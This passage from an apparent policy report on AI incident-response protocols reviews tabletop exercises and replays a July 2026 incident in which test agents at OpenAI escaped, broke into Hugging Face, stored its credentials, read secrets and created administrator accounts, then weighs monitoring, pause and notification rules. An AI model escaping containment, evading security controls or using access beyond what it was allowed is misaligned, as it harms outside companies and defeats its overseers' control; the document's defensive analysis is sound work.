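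Exercises in 2025 moved on to AI systems that nobody controls. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a two-hour game at RAND, a research organisation. The players acted as senior US security officials facing a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. In the game's timeline, they learned about a week later that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible.

The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI agent. They also realised that the government had no detailed plan and would depend on AI companies and network owners for information. A developer that admits "the agent was ours" in its first notice would therefore spare officials some dangerous guesswork. The game can't show how quickly such a notice would arrive, because the organisers supplied the answer.

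In Washington in April 2025, another group of participants received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) reports that one of them, Peter Huang, concluded that there was "no plan, no manual". Huang also doubted that anyone could write a plan for every such event, which is another reason for a protocol to include a default for events that nobody understands.

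In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, offers a shorter exercise, a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system that fails in a high-stakes setting. A small company could run an exercise of that length every quarter.

AI companies also hold private exercises. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were planning for the aftermath of a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. OpenAI told Axios that its teams work through a range of scenarios, while Anthropic declined to comment. The planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress. That may help the companies influence later laws, but it won't test whether an engineer can reach a hospital's security team at the weekend.

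Counting exercises is a weak measure of readiness. One criterion in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) is whether anyone has held an emergency exercise with an AI scenario since 2024, and either a four-hour discussion or a live test would meet it.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) suggests better measures, and Alder could collect all of them in one night. With the agreement of Birch's head of security, it would have a test agent enter a decoy file store at Birch at 02:00 on a Sunday, without telling the staff on call. It would then record:

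- how long staff took to assess the alert and declare a level;
- how long the agent stayed active;
- whether Birch replaced the password that the notice named;
- whether Birch could find the agent's traces from the notice alone.

On other nights, Alder should plant a harmless event that looks alarming. A team that sends a notice every time would do very well in the first test and badly in this one.

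### Replaying July 2026

Developers can also test a protocol against a past incident. Gomez and colleagues did this with their own criteria, asking what evidence was available at different times and which criterion it would have met. The table below applies the sample protocol to the Hugging Face breach in the same way.

| Date | What people at OpenAI knew | Level | Whom OpenAI would have told | Days saved |
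|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 July | Agents had used an internal server as a message board and a route to other machines | 2 | Other developers and an outside evaluator; JFrog once responders found the flaw | Up to 29 for other developers; none for JFrog |
| 16 July | An unidentified AI agent had broken into Hugging Face | 3, if someone connected this with the server | Hugging Face | Up to 4 |
| 19 July | Agents were misusing internal systems again | 2, or 3 if someone made the connection | Hugging Face, at Level 3 | 0 or 1 |
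| 20 July | The agents had stored Hugging Face's credentials | 3 | Hugging Face, owners of the services the agents used, other developers and government | None for Hugging Face or the public; unknown for the others |

On 4 July, a crashed server would not have met any trigger, but the activity that responders had found on 27 June already met Level 2. If OpenAI had declared Level 2 only then, other developers would have heard by 7 July, 29 days before the Black Hat talk made the earlier events public. The protocol would have saved less time if OpenAI told any of them privately. JFrog heard within a day of responders finding the compromise, so the protocol would not have informed it sooner.

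Hugging Face would not have received a notice at this level. It might have received one if responders had searched all outgoing traffic before restarting the tests, because agents had used six of its customers' tokens in May. A search limited to the compromised server would have missed that activity, which went through a different internal service in unrelated research. A notice on 5 July would have arrived 15 days before OpenAI's actual warning and six days before agents entered the production systems.

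**16 July.** OpenAI was one of the few companies running large numbers of agents on hacking tests, and its agents had recently taken over a server. The chance that they were also behind the Hugging Face breach was surely above 1%, but only someone who knew both facts could have seen that. A protocol should therefore require developers to search their own outgoing traffic within 24 hours of any public report of an attack by an unidentified agent.

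A Level 3 notice on 16 July would have come three days after the agents' last recorded action at Hugging Face, so it could not have stopped the theft, but it would have helped the company's investigators. The accompanying pause would probably have prevented the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

The 30-minute rule's largest benefit on 19 July would have been pausing the tests about four and a half to five hours earlier. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. Under the rule, the pause would have started by 12:33, or by 13:03 if the alert had taken half an hour to reach the right people. OpenAI's chronology shows agents reading secrets from cloud storage at 14:43, taking control of an underlying machine at 15:59 and creating a new administrator account at 16:48. A pause that covered the right runs would have come before all three.

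**20 July.** OpenAI met the protocol's requirements for Hugging Face and the public. It isn't known when OpenAI told the owners of the other services, or whether it notified any government within 24 hours.

All these savings look larger in hindsight. The table pools facts that different teams held and leaves out the harmless alerts they also had to review. Its triggers also come from people who knew how the breach had happened. A fairer test would be to run the protocol on a month without a known incident and count the unnecessary notices.

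No threshold would have helped from 8 to 13 July, when the agents got out and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's chronology records no alert in that period, so its staff had nothing to compare with a threshold. A threshold also would not have helped against the previously unknown flaws that the agents exploited, which only better monitoring or stronger barriers could have dealt with.

### What OpenAI changed

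OpenAI announced changes to its incident response in its August report. Its monitoring of agents' written reasoning now feeds a system meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI is also building software to end tests automatically if nobody answers, and tools to halt a whole type of test across the company.

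OpenAI will add a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The protocol will set a response for each level of severity and specify which teams must take part. Planned triggers include attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents and evasion of another company's security controls. OpenAI is also adding severity thresholds to training to determine whether staff contain a problem immediately, correct it during the run or fix it before the next one.

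These triggers fit the breach well. Under them, the on-call staff would have had much more difficulty letting the test continue on 27 June.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved its detection of such behaviour after studying this incident. The alert on 27 June came much earlier than that and didn't prevent the breach, so the duty to pause probably matters more than paging the team sooner.

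The plan is weaker on warning outsiders. OpenAI will clarify who coordinates notices to affected parties "where appropriate", but its list of changes includes no deadline for sending them. Staff could meet the 30-minute limit for pausing a test and still take weeks to call the company whose systems the agents had entered.

### Signs that a protocol is failing

A developer or its outside reviewer should look for these signs:

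- Nobody ever declares a level. If past records suggest one Level 2 event a month, six months without any would happen by chance only about once in 400 times.
- Most notices go out in the last hour before the deadline, which suggests that staff treat the limit as a target.
- Every notice proves correct. The thresholds allow confidential notices with a 1% or 5% chance of being right, so a perfect record means that people are waiting for near certainty.
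- Executives approve every request for a delay, often for the same reason.
- Staff often raise levels later but hardly ever lower them, so their first assessments are too low.
- Outsiders find incidents first, as they did repeatedly with OpenAI's agents in September 2026.

Incidents found by outsiders can also help estimate how many remain unknown. Suppose a developer's own review finds 40 incidents, and independent researchers find ten, eight of which are already on the developer's list. The review caught 80% of the researchers' cases, so if it caught the same share of all incidents, the total is about 40 ÷ 0.8, or 50. Together, the two lists contain 42 distinct incidents, which leaves about eight that nobody has found.

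The estimate assumes that the two searches are independent, but they rarely are. Researchers mostly find what agents leave on public websites, which is also what the developer can find most easily. Intrusions into private systems may be missing from both lists, so the true number is probably higher than the estimate.
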